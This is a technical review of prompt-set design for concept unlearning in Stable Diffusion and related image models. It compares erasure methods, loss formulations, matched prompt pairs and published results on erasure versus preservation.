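# Prompt Sets for Concept Unlearning: How Their Size and Diversity Affect Erasure and Preservation

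## What fine-tuning prompts do in concept unlearning

Concept unlearning, which many papers call concept erasure, changes the weights of a trained generative model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a named actor, a cartoon character, an artist's style or nudity. Most of the work concerns text-to-image models, especially Stable Diffusion. Its weights are public, so anyone can download them and switch off a safety filter that sits outside the model. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a standard list of 4,703 risky prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

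An unlearning run needs little material, most of it text. The person running it supplies one or more *fine-tuning prompts*, which contain the *target concept* that the model should stop producing. Together, these prompts form the *prompt set*. The person usually also supplies an *anchor*, the replacement towards which the run steers the target, such as "a man" for a named actor. Some early methods used only the concept's name as a prompt, while later work varies the words around the name. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result, that 5 to 10 short, varied prompts removed an actor about as well as 50 did.

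### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network (a U-Net) and a decoder. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector for each. In "a photo of Henry Cavill", "Henry" and "Cavill" each have their own vector. The vectors for a prompt c make up its text embedding, τ(c).

Generation starts from random noise in a compressed space, whose points are known as latents. At each step the U-Net takes the current latent, the time step (which fixes how much noise remains) and the text embedding, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler removes part of that noise and repeats. After the last step the decoder turns the latent into a picture. The network acquired this ability from captioned images: compress an image, add random noise ε, and train the network to predict what went in. The loss is

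$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\|_2^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at time step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$, the double bars with the small 2s denote the squared length of the difference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noises and time steps.

The prompt enters the U-Net at its cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes each of these layers as having two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn a token's embedding into a key and a value. The queries come from the unfinished image. Comparing queries with keys gives an attention map, which weights each token by its relevance to each region of the image. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the key determines where in the picture "Cavill" has an effect,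 and the value determines what that effect is. The other layers work only on visual features, so they help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

### The loss on noise predictions

If the model must not draw Grumpy Cat, it has to draw something else. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let the user name that something, a broader or similar concept such as "cat", and this is where the anchor comes from. Output-based methods turn the idea into a loss on noise predictions. In the general form that Pham and colleagues give, with the weight λ that some methods add, training looks for edited weights θ′ that minimise

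$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c_e)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_a)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c_p)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_p)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c)$ is the original model's noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))$, and the weights θ stay frozen. The edited model, whose weights θ′ start as a copy of θ, predicts $\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c)$ for the same latent and time step. The prompt $c_e$ contains the target, $c_a$ is the anchor prompt, and $c_p$ names something the model should keep. The first term pulls the edited model's prediction for the target toward the original model's prediction for the anchor. The second is the preservation term, weighted by λ.

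In the following example of one training step, the target prompt is "a photo of Henry Cavill" and the anchor prompt is "a photo of a man".

1. Pick a random time step and obtain a noisy latent for it. Methods differ in how: Gandikota and colleagues partly denoise a latent with the model under edit, while Kumari and colleagues add noise to a ready-made picture of the anchor.
2. Feed the latent, the time step and "a photo of a man" to the frozen original. Its noise prediction is the answer to copy.
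3. Feed the same latent and time step to the edited copy, this time with "a photo of Henry Cavill".
4. Square the difference between the two predictions. On the first pass the two networks are still identical, so the whole difference comes from the change of words.
5. Give both networks a protected prompt, say "a photo of a woman", and square that difference too. On the first pass it is zero. It grows only as the edited weights drift.
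6. Adjust θ′ slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and start again with a new latent and a new time step.

No photograph of the real Cavill enters at any point; the original model's own predictions supply the training signal.

The number of prompts is therefore not the number of training examples. Gandikota and colleagues ran their method for 1,000 steps with one example per step, and *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same settings. If the only prompt is an artist's name, the run makes 1,000 updates from that one piece of text, each with its own noise and time step. If the run stays at 1,000 steps and draws prompts evenly, each prompt gets about 200 updates in a set of 5 and about 20 in a set of 50, so the larger set covers more varied wording but repeats each prompt less often. The number of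 examples also exceeds the number of prompts in the 2023 recipe from Kumari and colleagues, which made 1,000 images from 200 prompts and adds fresh noise each time it uses an image.

### The loss on cross-attention weights

Closed-form methods do without noise and latents. They look for new cross-attention matrices that send the target's embedding where the anchor's embedding used to go:

$$\min_{W'}\;\sum_{(e,a)\in E}\|W'e-Wa\|_2^2+\sum_{p\in P}\|W'p-Wp\|_2^2$$

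$W$ is an original matrix ($W_k$ or $W_v$ in some layer) and $W'$ its replacement. The small letters are text embeddings: $e$ of a target, $a$ of its anchor and $p$ of a concept to keep. $E$ is the set of all target-anchor pairs and $P$ the set of everything to keep. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so one formula gives the answer:

$$W'=\Big(\sum_{E}W a\,e^{\top}+\sum_{P}W p\,p^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}e\,e^{\top}+\sum_{P}p\,p^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

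The small ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the −1 marks a matrix inverse. The inverse may not exist when the sums contain only a few embeddings, because each embedding has hundreds of dimensions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates the loss with a third term that guarantees that the inverse exists and also helps preservation. When a name has several tokens, Gandikota and colleagues match the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor, so they map "Cavill" to "man".

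In this family, each embedding enters the sums once and there is no noise to redraw, so the number of embeddings is the number of training examples. A finding about prompt counts in one family may well not hold in the other. The families also differ greatly in running time. Pham and colleagues timed the closed-form method UCE at 3 seconds and the output-based method AGE at just over five hours.

### Five base methods

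Most of the experiments on prompt sets add prompts to one of five existing methods. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from the first of the two 2023 papers by Gandikota and colleagues, is the oldest, and it fits the general loss only loosely. It has no anchor prompt. The answer to copy is

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c_e))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the original model's prediction for an empty prompt and η is the strength of the push. With η at zero, the target would simply behave like an empty prompt. With η at 1 or more, training drives the prediction past that point, away from the concept. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits named styles; ESD-u changes the other layers and suits content such as nudity, which can appear without the word. The original loss has no preservation term, and *CRCE*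 (2025) criticises it for leaving related concepts out of account. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation to newer flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) is the closed-form method above. AP (Adversarial Preservation) is output-based and steers the target to a neutral anchor such as "a photo". Before each update, it searches a vocabulary for the concept that the edit is currently changing most and adds that concept to the preservation term. AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure) searches for the anchor as well. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) designed it to find a close relative of the target that is not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer". Their paper, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, calls the anchor the "target concept", the reverse of the usage here. ACE (Anti-Editing Concept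 Erasure, 2025), which Pham and colleagues class as output-based, aims to keep the concept out of edited images as well as newly generated ones.

### How to read the scores

*Erasure* is how completely the target concept is gone from the model's output. *Preservation*, also called retention, is how well the model still produces everything else. Several measures are used for both, with higher scores better for one and lower scores better for the other.

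| Measure | What it measures | Good for erasure | Good for preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-i | Similarity between the edited model's image and the original model's image | Low | High |
| CLIP-t | Match between an image and its prompt | Low | High |
| LPIPS | Perceptual difference between the edited model's image and the original's | High | Low |
| FID | Distance between a large set of generated images and a set of real ones | Not used | Low |
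| GPT-score | Likeness to a reference picture of a person or character | Low | High |
| ESR-k | Share of target images in which a classifier's top k guesses omit the erased object | High | Not used |
| PSR-k | Share of other images in which the top k guesses include the right object | Not used | High |

CLIP-i and CLIP-t are both CLIP scores. CLIP maps images and texts into a shared space, and the scores measure how close two of them are in that space. The GPT-score, despite its name, comes from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B in these experiments. The model rates each image from 0 (no resemblance) to 4 (clearly the same person), and Pham and colleagues convert the ratings to percentages. An average of 25% can mean a faint likeness of the actor in every image or a clear one in a quarter of them.

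ESR-k scores after unlearning need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. In the object tests of Pham and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion already had an ESR-1 of 88% for "cassette player", because the classifier's top prediction was usually something else. Its ESR-5 was 6.8%. For an object like this, a high ESR-1 after unlearning is almost no evidence of erasure, so ESR-5 is the better measure.

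FID, by contrast, can miss damage. Researchers usually compute it on images generated from 30,000 everyday captions in the COCO dataset. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at η = 1, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, but the edit lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ten ordinary objects by 7%.

### Stronger erasure and damaged neighbours

Stronger edits removed slightly more nudity but caused a much larger loss of object accuracy. The edit with the 7% loss removed 83% of nudity. At η = 3 the edit removed 88% and the loss was 14%, and at η = 10 it removed 92% and the loss was 34%.

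Different methods show a similar pattern. In the AP paper, Bui and colleagues erased five object classes at once and tested preservation on the other five. UCE's erasure score (ESR-5) was 100%, but its preservation score (PSR-5) was only 49.5%, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model. AP erased slightly less (96.1%) but preserved far more (79.9%). ESD did worse than AP on both measures, at 88.9% and 56.1%. Erasure and preservation therefore tend strongly to trade off, but not at a fixed rate, and a better choice of what to train on can improve both.

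The damage is also uneven. When Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" for the AGE study, the model became much worse at drawing related dog breeds, while most of the vehicles, instruments and buildings in the test hardly changed. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time and which got worse whatever the researchers erased. The closed-form loss helps explain the harm to closely related concepts. $W'$ is a linear map, so it gives similar outputs for embeddings that lie close together, and an edit that changes one output tends to change the other unless the preservation term holds it in place. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for this harm by having the edited model draw the 100 dictionary words closest to the target in CLIP's embedding space. It compares seven methods on this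 and five other criteria, including image quality and resistance to attack, and no method was best on all six.

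## Why the concept's name alone is too narrow

People can ask for a car by typing "car" alone, but they can also use a synonym ("automobile"), a scene ("a car parked outside a bakery"), added attributes ("a small red car") or a description that omits the name ("a four-wheeled vehicle for commuting"). A prompt set has to cover all of these because the model should not draw a car however the request is worded.

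Each wording has a different text embedding. The words around "car" change its vector, "automobile" has its own vector, and the description contains no token for "car". A keyword baseline, an unlearning method that trains only on the name or on one fixed template, uses just one of these embeddings. Its edit can still affect the other wordings, just as it affects related concepts, but how much depends heavily on the wording.

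### Noise in the embedding

Pham and colleagues tested how exact an embedding has to be for the unedited Stable Diffusion to draw the concept. They added random Gaussian noise to the embedding of the fixed prompt "a photo of Cassette Player", generated images, and checked whether a classifier's top five guesses included a cassette player. They did the same for "church", and for "nudity" they used a detector of exposed body parts instead of the classifier.

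| Noise ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player, top-5 detection (%) | 97 | 100 | 74 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| Church, top-5 detection (%) | 100 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 4 | 2 |
| Nudity, number of unsafe images | 100 | 100 | 91 | 48 | 4 | 2 |

The concept therefore occupies a region of the embedding space with no sharp boundary, not a single point. At a ratio of 0.3, most images still contained the concept, though sometimes less of it, as the number of exposed body parts had dropped from 779 to 505.

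The test involved no edited model, so it does not show whether an edit trained on the name leaves the rest of the region untouched. Pham and colleagues say only that such an edit "may" leave nearby variants insufficiently constrained in their main discussion, but in their appendix they take the result as proof that varied prompts are necessary, which does not follow. Random noise is also a poor substitute for language, because a synonym moves the embedding in a particular direction and nothing in the test links a ratio of 0.3 to any change of wording.

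### Synonyms and descriptions after an edit

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested edited models directly. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts: objects, celebrities, art styles, brand logos and kinds of unsafe content. For each of the 79 objects they used

- the name;
- ten compound words, such as "cutecat";
- ten variants, such as "kitten" for "cat";
- five one-sentence descriptions without the name;
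- five longer descriptions without the name.

ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. For the short descriptions, the researchers asked it to describe the object in one sentence without using its name or any variant of it. For the long ones, they asked it to add more detail. One prompt for "dog" describes a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers then read 94 descriptions from all five domains and tried to pick the right concept from five options. They were correct for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

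The researchers generated 30 images per prompt and scored each method by the percentage of images without the concept. The table below instead shows the percentage of images that still contained the concept. MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines a closed-form edit with light fine-tuning.

| Model | Name | Compound word | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
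| ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

MACE's erasure score fell from 98.6 for the name to 70.5 for long descriptions. Wei and colleagues conclude that the methods remove concepts only superficially, but the first row of the table suggests a milder reading. Long descriptions produced the object in 77% of the unedited model's images. ESD halved that share, and UCE and MACE cut it by more than 60%. General damage to the model cannot explain UCE's reduction, because UCE drew randomly chosen other objects almost as reliably as before (93.4%, compared with 94.4%). An edit aimed at the name therefore affects much of the region, but its effect weakens as the wording moves away from the name.

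Varying the sentence around a concept's name may not be enough to erase the concept from prompts that describe it without naming it. MACE trains on a range of sentence templates, yet it did slightly worse than UCE on descriptions. Pham and colleagues found something similar for Mario. Twenty varied prompts containing his name made ESD better at erasing him from prompts that named him, but worse when the prompt described a stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and blue overalls. On that description, the GPT-score rose from 48.5% to 59.1%.

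Descriptions of some concepts rarely produce them, even in the unedited model. It drew a recognisable celebrity in only 4% of images from short descriptions and 7.5% from long ones, so the high erasure scores for celebrities on these prompts are almost no evidence that the edit worked. By contrast, long descriptions of unsafe content produced it in 39% of the unedited model's images, and ESD, UCE and MACE only reduced that to between 29% and 35%.

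Small differences in these figures are not reliable. In a check on four objects, the classifier's labels overlapped closely with the correct ones on the unedited model's images (0.97 out of 1) but much less on images from edited models (0.68). Classifier errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between names and long descriptions, but they could explain the gap between UCE and MACE on descriptions.

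### Attributes and subclasses

A prompt can also bypass an edit even when it contains the target's name. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combines the names of 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. An object can appear with no attribute (1 prompt), one (9), two (27) or three (27), which makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The study applied six unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt.

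Before unlearning, a CLIP classifier found the object in 92.7% of the images. Afterwards it still found the erased object in 23% to 34%, depending on the method, and three other vision models gave similar figures. Erasure worked better when the prompt was only the object's name. With "cup" erased, only about 8% to 10% of images for "cup" still contained one, although this is a single object and the other figures are averages. Erasure generally weakened as the prompt gained attributes. For example, all the methods suppressed "a bird", but the models still drew "a red bird".

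The grid includes requests that few people would make, such as a large green rubber elephant, so these averages do not estimate how often an ordinary user would bypass the edit. The results also vary widely by object. With SPM, the weakest of the six methods, 86% of the images for the teddy bear prompts still showed a teddy bear, but only 21% of those for the fork prompts showed a fork. Part of this difference arises because even the unedited model produced a recognisable fork only 37% of the time.

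Erasing a broad concept by name can also leave the model able to generate its members. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, buses and their attribute variants, between 92% and 95% of the images still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before the edit. For "kitchen" items, the share fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%. A prompt set meant to remove a whole category should therefore include its members by name.

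Saha and colleagues tried to erase an object's name together with all 63 of its attribute variants in a single edit, but the models still generated couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better, so the way a method uses the prompts matters as well as their coverage.

### Writing synonyms and descriptions for training

Language models can write the wordings that the concept's name leaves out. In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) remove unsafe content with a method that starts with a closed-form edit. They build the prompts for this edit as follows.

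1. Ask GPT-4o for a list of words and phrases that a content filter for the concept should contain. For "sexual", they asked for 20.
2. Put each word or phrase into 15 sentence templates, which gives 300 target prompts.
3. Put a safe opposite, such as "a person wearing clothes", into the same templates, so that the two sides form matched pairs.

The supplement to *TRCE* gives results for lists of different lengths. The tests used 931 sexual prompts from a standard collection and several sets of adversarial prompts, which attack tools built to bypass safety edits. The percentages are the share of images with exposed body parts.

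| Synonyms | Templates | Standard prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 19.9% | 57.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 25.0% | 50.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 15 | 5.8% | 7.5% |

Synonyms and sentence templates both helped, but neither was enough alone. The researchers normalised the loss so that a longer list did not automatically carry more weight, which makes it more likely that the gain came from variety. The supplement also says that a suitable amount of variety improves preservation, but its figures do not support this. FID, measured here against the original model's images instead of real ones, worsened from 10.9 with one synonym to 11.9 with 20 and 12.7 with 50.

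Some unsafe prompts, such as "A photo of a woman without clothes", contain no word that belongs on such a list, because the meaning comes from the whole phrase. Chen and colleagues therefore edit the response to the marker that the text encoder places at the end of the prompt, and leave out the keyword's own embedding. The marker's embedding takes in meaning from all the words before it. The model drew a clothed woman when they blocked every end marker's influence on the picture, but the nudity came back when they left one or two active.

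A language model can also write descriptions of a concept that leave out its name. *ACE: Attentional Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Carter, 2025) uses such descriptions in a method that shares only its abbreviation with Anti-Editing Concept Erasure. Attentional Concept Erasure first weakens the target's tokens in the cross-attention layers and then briefly fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuning prompts contain the name, its synonyms, and GPT-4 descriptions that avoid the name. Carter runs some of these prompts through the partly edited model and makes sure the training set includes those that still produce the concept.

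In a test on 100 erased celebrities, a face recogniser identified the celebrity in 1.2% of images after the full procedure, 8% without the descriptive prompts, and 15% without any fine-tuning.

The rise from 1.2% to 8% when descriptions were left out shows that training on them helped to erase the *name*. The benefit may have come from the extra variety or simply from the extra prompts, since leaving out the descriptions also made the set smaller. The test prompts all had the form "a portrait of" followed by the name, so the percentages don't measure whether descriptions could still produce the face. The only evidence on that is an informal search, in which Carter found a few descriptions that still produced a recognisable face. Carter gives the percentages in a single passage of prose, without repeated runs, so they are weaker evidence than the tables in *TRCE*.

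### A checklist for "car"

The table applies these findings to one target concept. The examples are illustrations, and no experiment has tested this exact set.

| Wording | Example prompts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare name | "a car", "a photo of a car" | Is it in the set at all? |
| Synonym or paraphrase | "a photo of an automobile", "a motorcar" | Does the word have a second, harmless meaning? |
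| Subclass | "a taxi", "a sports car" | Are the common kinds there by name? |
| Scene | "a car parked outside a bakery" | Is the car still the main subject? |
| Attributes | "a small red car", "a large blue car" | Do the colours and sizes vary? |
| Description without the name | "a four-wheeled vehicle for commuting" | Does it fit a van or a bus just as well? |

The first row is easy to forget once the others are full. When Pham and colleagues trained ESD on varied scenes for five objects, erasure on the plainest prompts was 69%, compared with 93% for the keyword baseline. The last row carries the greatest risk for preservation, because a loose description of a car also fits similar vehicles. "A four-wheeled vehicle" should be made more specific or removed, and vans and buses are good candidates for the retention set, which lists what the edit must leave unchanged.

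With a list of candidates for each row, the rest of the work takes four steps.

1. Generate several images from each candidate with the unedited model, and drop any prompt that rarely produces a car. Such a prompt has little to teach the edit, and in a test it would look like a success.
2. Split the remaining prompts in each row into a training group and a test group.
3. Run a first edit on part of the training group, then try the rest of that group on the edited model. Add the prompts that still produce cars and run the edit again from the original weights.
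4. Use the test group only at the end. If its prompts find their way into training, a good score may mean only that the model has learned those particular sentences.

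## Pairing each target prompt with a matching anchor prompt

Each target prompt in the set also needs an anchor prompt. One-sided augmentation adds words, or context, only to the target prompt, so it pairs "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" with the plain anchor "a photo of a man". Matched pairs add the same context to the anchor, which becomes "a photo of a man waving". In a test with five erased objects, the edited model still drew other objects recognisably in 48% of images after one-sided augmentation and in 91% after training on matched pairs.

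### How Diversified Unlearning builds its pairs

Pham and colleagues propose Diversified Unlearning, an add-on for existing unlearning methods. Its version for output-based methods is called *Diversified Prompting*.

1. Give a language model such as GPT-4o a rule for writing contexts and one example. For a celebrity, the rule is to add a simple everyday action, such as "smiling" or "gesturing".
2. Generate images from each candidate target prompt and run a recognition model on them. Keep the prompts whose images clearly show the target.
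3. Attach each remaining context to both the target and the anchor. "Henry Cavill waving" is the paper's own example of a target prompt. Its partner here, "a man waving", is an illustration, because the paper gives no example of the anchor side.
4. Run the base method as usual, with these pairs in place of its single target prompt and anchor. The main experiments used 20 pairs per concept.

The kind of context depends on the target. Contexts for an artist's style vary the subject of the picture, and those for nudity vary who or what appears ("nudity portrait", "nudity figure"). Objects do not perform actions, so their contexts place them in a scene, such as a cassette player on a stage floor during band practice. The scene takes up part of the picture, which makes the target less prominent. One training prompt for styles asked for a fox with a bushy tail in the style of Kelly McKernan. According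 to Pham and colleagues, McKernan never painted one, so the prompt may bring out little of the style. Step 2 should remove such prompts, but reliable recognisers for artistic styles are hard to find.

The loss keeps the general form for output-based methods and adds the context to both sides of the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c+c_e)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c+c_a)\|_2^2+\delta\,\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c_p)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_p)\|_2^2\Big]$$

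Here $c$ is a context from the set, and the plus sign joins its words to the target or the anchor. The switch δ is 1 if the base method has a preservation term and 0 otherwise. One-sided augmentation uses the same formula with $\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_a)$ in place of $\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c+c_a)$.

The formula does not show how to use the pairs with ESD, which has no anchor prompt and instead pushes the prediction away from the target. Pham and colleagues do not explain how they did this, and they do not list the anchors they used for any method. Their paired versions may therefore differ from the keyword baselines in the anchor as well as in the added contexts.

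### Why the pairs count as contrastive

In Diversified Unlearning, Pham and colleagues use "contrastive" to describe the prompt pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the person or thing they name, so at the start of training that is the only source of difference between the two noise predictions. The method does not use a contrastive loss, which normally pulls matching examples together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

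With one-sided augmentation, the difference between target and anchor includes the context too. If the target prompt is "Henry Cavill waving in a park" and the prediction to copy comes from "a man", that prediction reflects neither the wave nor the park. Copying it trains the model to drop both along with the actor, as well as every other context in the set.

A similar problem can arise even when the target prompt is only a name. Pham and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose pictures often include a business suit or an American flag. The loss doesn't distinguish the man from the suit. Matched prompts help only with what their context mentions. If no context mentions the suit, the anchor prompt may well produce a man in a T-shirt, and training still teaches the model to remove the suit along with Obama.

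The first term also gives the edited model only prompts that contain the target. It controls what "Henry Cavill waving" produces but has no direct effect on "a woman waving" or "a golf ball". If pairs protect those prompts, it is presumably because they require a smaller change to the weights.

Steering one text towards another predates Diversified Unlearning. In the AGE paper, Bui and colleagues describe TIME, a closed-form method from 2023 that could map an unwanted concept to an acceptable one. Chen and colleagues also used matched pairs before Diversified Unlearning, in *TRCE* (2025).

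*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) corrects the flow-matching model Flux while it generates an image and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not unlearning in the strict sense. At each step, the method explicitly computes the difference between the two prompts by subtracting the velocity Flux predicts for the target prompt from the one it predicts for the anchor prompt. This gives a direction from the target to the anchor, for instance from "a painting by Van Gogh" to "a painting".

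When they applied such a correction for nudity to every image, the number of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 22, but the CLIP-t score on everyday captions dropped from 30.9 to 24.8. When they applied it only to images that were heading towards the target, the count was 155 and the score was 30.2. The comparison is not exact because the two versions also scale the correction differently, but it suggests that a direction taken from a pair can damage other images if nothing limits where it applies.

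### Matched pairs compared with one-sided augmentation

Pham and colleagues compared keyword, one-sided and paired prompts for erasing objects. They erased either one object (garbage truck) or five at once, and tested erasure on prompts ranging from the bare name to full scenes. They tested preservation on five other objects, such as a chain saw and a golf ball, for which the unedited model's PSR-5 was 96.1%.

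The comparison also includes AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method that builds on ESD and trains on adversarially altered versions of the target prompt. Pham and colleagues treat those alterations as another kind of one-sided variety, so they give AdvUnlearn no separate one-sided row.

| Method and prompts | Five objects: ESR-5 | Five objects: PSR-5 | Garbage truck: ESR-5 | Garbage truck: PSR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
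| ESD, keyword | 75.4% | 63.4% | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| ESD, one-sided | 95.8% | 48.4% | 100% | 72.9% |
| ESD, pairs | 82.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% | 93.3% |
| AP, keyword | 82.9% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 86.4% |
| AP, one-sided | 95.7% | 63.6% | 100% | 79.9% |
| AP, pairs | 83.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
| AdvUnlearn, original | 99.0% | 60.4% | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| AdvUnlearn, pairs | 97.4% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% |

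With ESD and five objects, one-sided augmentation raised erasure by 20 points over the keyword baseline but lowered preservation by 15. Matched pairs raised preservation by 28 points but erasure by only 7, about a third of the gain from one-sided augmentation. With AP, nearly all of that method's erasure gain disappeared when matched pairs were used, as erasure was 83.6%, compared with 82.9% for the baseline. AdvUnlearn had the best combination, as matched pairs lowered its erasure by less than 2 points and raised its preservation by 31.

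These rows are the best evidence for pairing because the one-sided sets also vary the target prompts, yet they made preservation worse. Variety alone therefore cannot explain the better preservation with paired prompts. The study reports no repeated runs, but the gaps in preservation between one-sided and paired prompts (43 points for ESD and 29 for AP) are much larger than chance is likely to produce.

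The erasure lost by using pairs may also matter less than it seems. After one-sided augmentation, the ESD model failed to draw about half of the objects it was supposed to keep. A model with that much general damage will often fail to draw the erased objects too, and ESR-5 counts each of those failures as successful erasure.

With AP, as with ESD, pairs did worst on the plainest prompts. On the bare name, ESR-5 was 96.6% for the keyword baseline but only 69.6% for pairs. Pairs raised the average ESR-5 on the four kinds of longer prompt from 79.5% to 87.1%. An obvious remedy is to keep the bare name and its plain anchor in the paired set, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

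### Ten celebrities and two brands

In another test, Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once, including Henry Cavill, Margot Robbie and Elon Musk. They tested preservation on 15 others, such as Taylor Swift. The table gives the GPT-scores.

| Method | Erased celebrities: keyword | Erased celebrities: pairs | Other celebrities: keyword | Other celebrities: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78% | 5.50% | 31.68% | 46.15% |
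| AP | 13.55% | 6.10% | 14.97% | 51.15% |
| AGE | 18.84% | 12.59% | 6.98% | 12.59% |
| ACE | 29.45% | 13.53% | 76.72% | 75.05% |

The keyword version of AP damaged famous faces in general, leaving the celebrities it should have kept hardly more recognisable than those it erased. Pairing the prompts widened the gap between the two groups from about 1 point to 45, making the edit far more selective. Pairing also made ESD more selective. A lot of damage remained, though. After ESD with pairs erased ten people, the other celebrities scored 46%, compared with 85% after it erased only Cavill.

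For ACE, using pairs halved the likeness of the erased celebrities and lowered preservation by less than 2 points. AGE did badly with either kind of prompt. Its two scores with pairs are identical to two decimals, so one of them may be a copying error. The CLIP-i score for the other celebrities rose from 42.3 to 64.2, which suggests a larger improvement.

This test has no one-sided version, so it measures the combined effect of variety and pairing. When the prompt was only the concept's name, the keyword versions of ESD, AP and AGE erased better.

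Only the test on brand logos measures whether the rest of the picture stays intact when the target disappears. Pham and colleagues erased "apple" and "mcdonalds" separately and used 125 and 138 prompts from a trademark-removal benchmark. One score measures how much of the brand remains, and the other measures how well the device, food or background around it is preserved.

| Brand and method | Brand remaining: keyword | Brand remaining: pairs | Surroundings preserved: keyword | Surroundings preserved: pairs |
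|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple", ESD | 16.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 78.9% |
| "apple", AP | 13.6% | 9.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| "mcdonalds", ESD | 0% | 0% | 17.7% | 31.9% |
| "mcdonalds", AP | 0% | 0% | 27.2% | 35.5% |

Pairs helped preserve the surroundings in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. For "mcdonalds", however, both methods still lost most of the picture. The benchmark's overall score obscures this loss because it averages brand removal and preservation, so a model that removed the logo by ruining every picture would still score 50%. ESD with pairs scores 65.9% for "mcdonalds", with 100% brand removal but only 31.9% preservation.

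### Choosing the anchor

Pairing gives both prompts the same context, but someone still has to choose the concept that replaces the target. In the AGE study, Bui and colleagues erased five objects one at a time and repeated each edit with seven different anchors. They measured how often the edited model could still generate each of 25 concepts, including four related to each target.

- **Synonyms** did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least.
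- **Close relatives**, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", gave the best preservation among the anchors that erased well.
- **Broader categories**, such as "dog", still damaged related concepts and erased slightly less well.
- **Unrelated concepts** did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

AGE automates the search for a close relative. In the notation used above, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}\;\max_{c_a}\Big[\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c_e)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_a)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon^{\text{new}}(c_a)-\epsilon^{\text{old}}(c_a)\|_2^2\Big]$$

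The maximisation picks the anchor and the minimisation trains the weights. The first term is small for a synonym, because the two names lead to similar predictions, so maximising it avoids synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is currently disturbing, which are usually related to the target. The first term alone could also favour distant concepts, but AGE considers only the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the target. It can blend several of these entries into one anchor, and it updates the choice at every training step.

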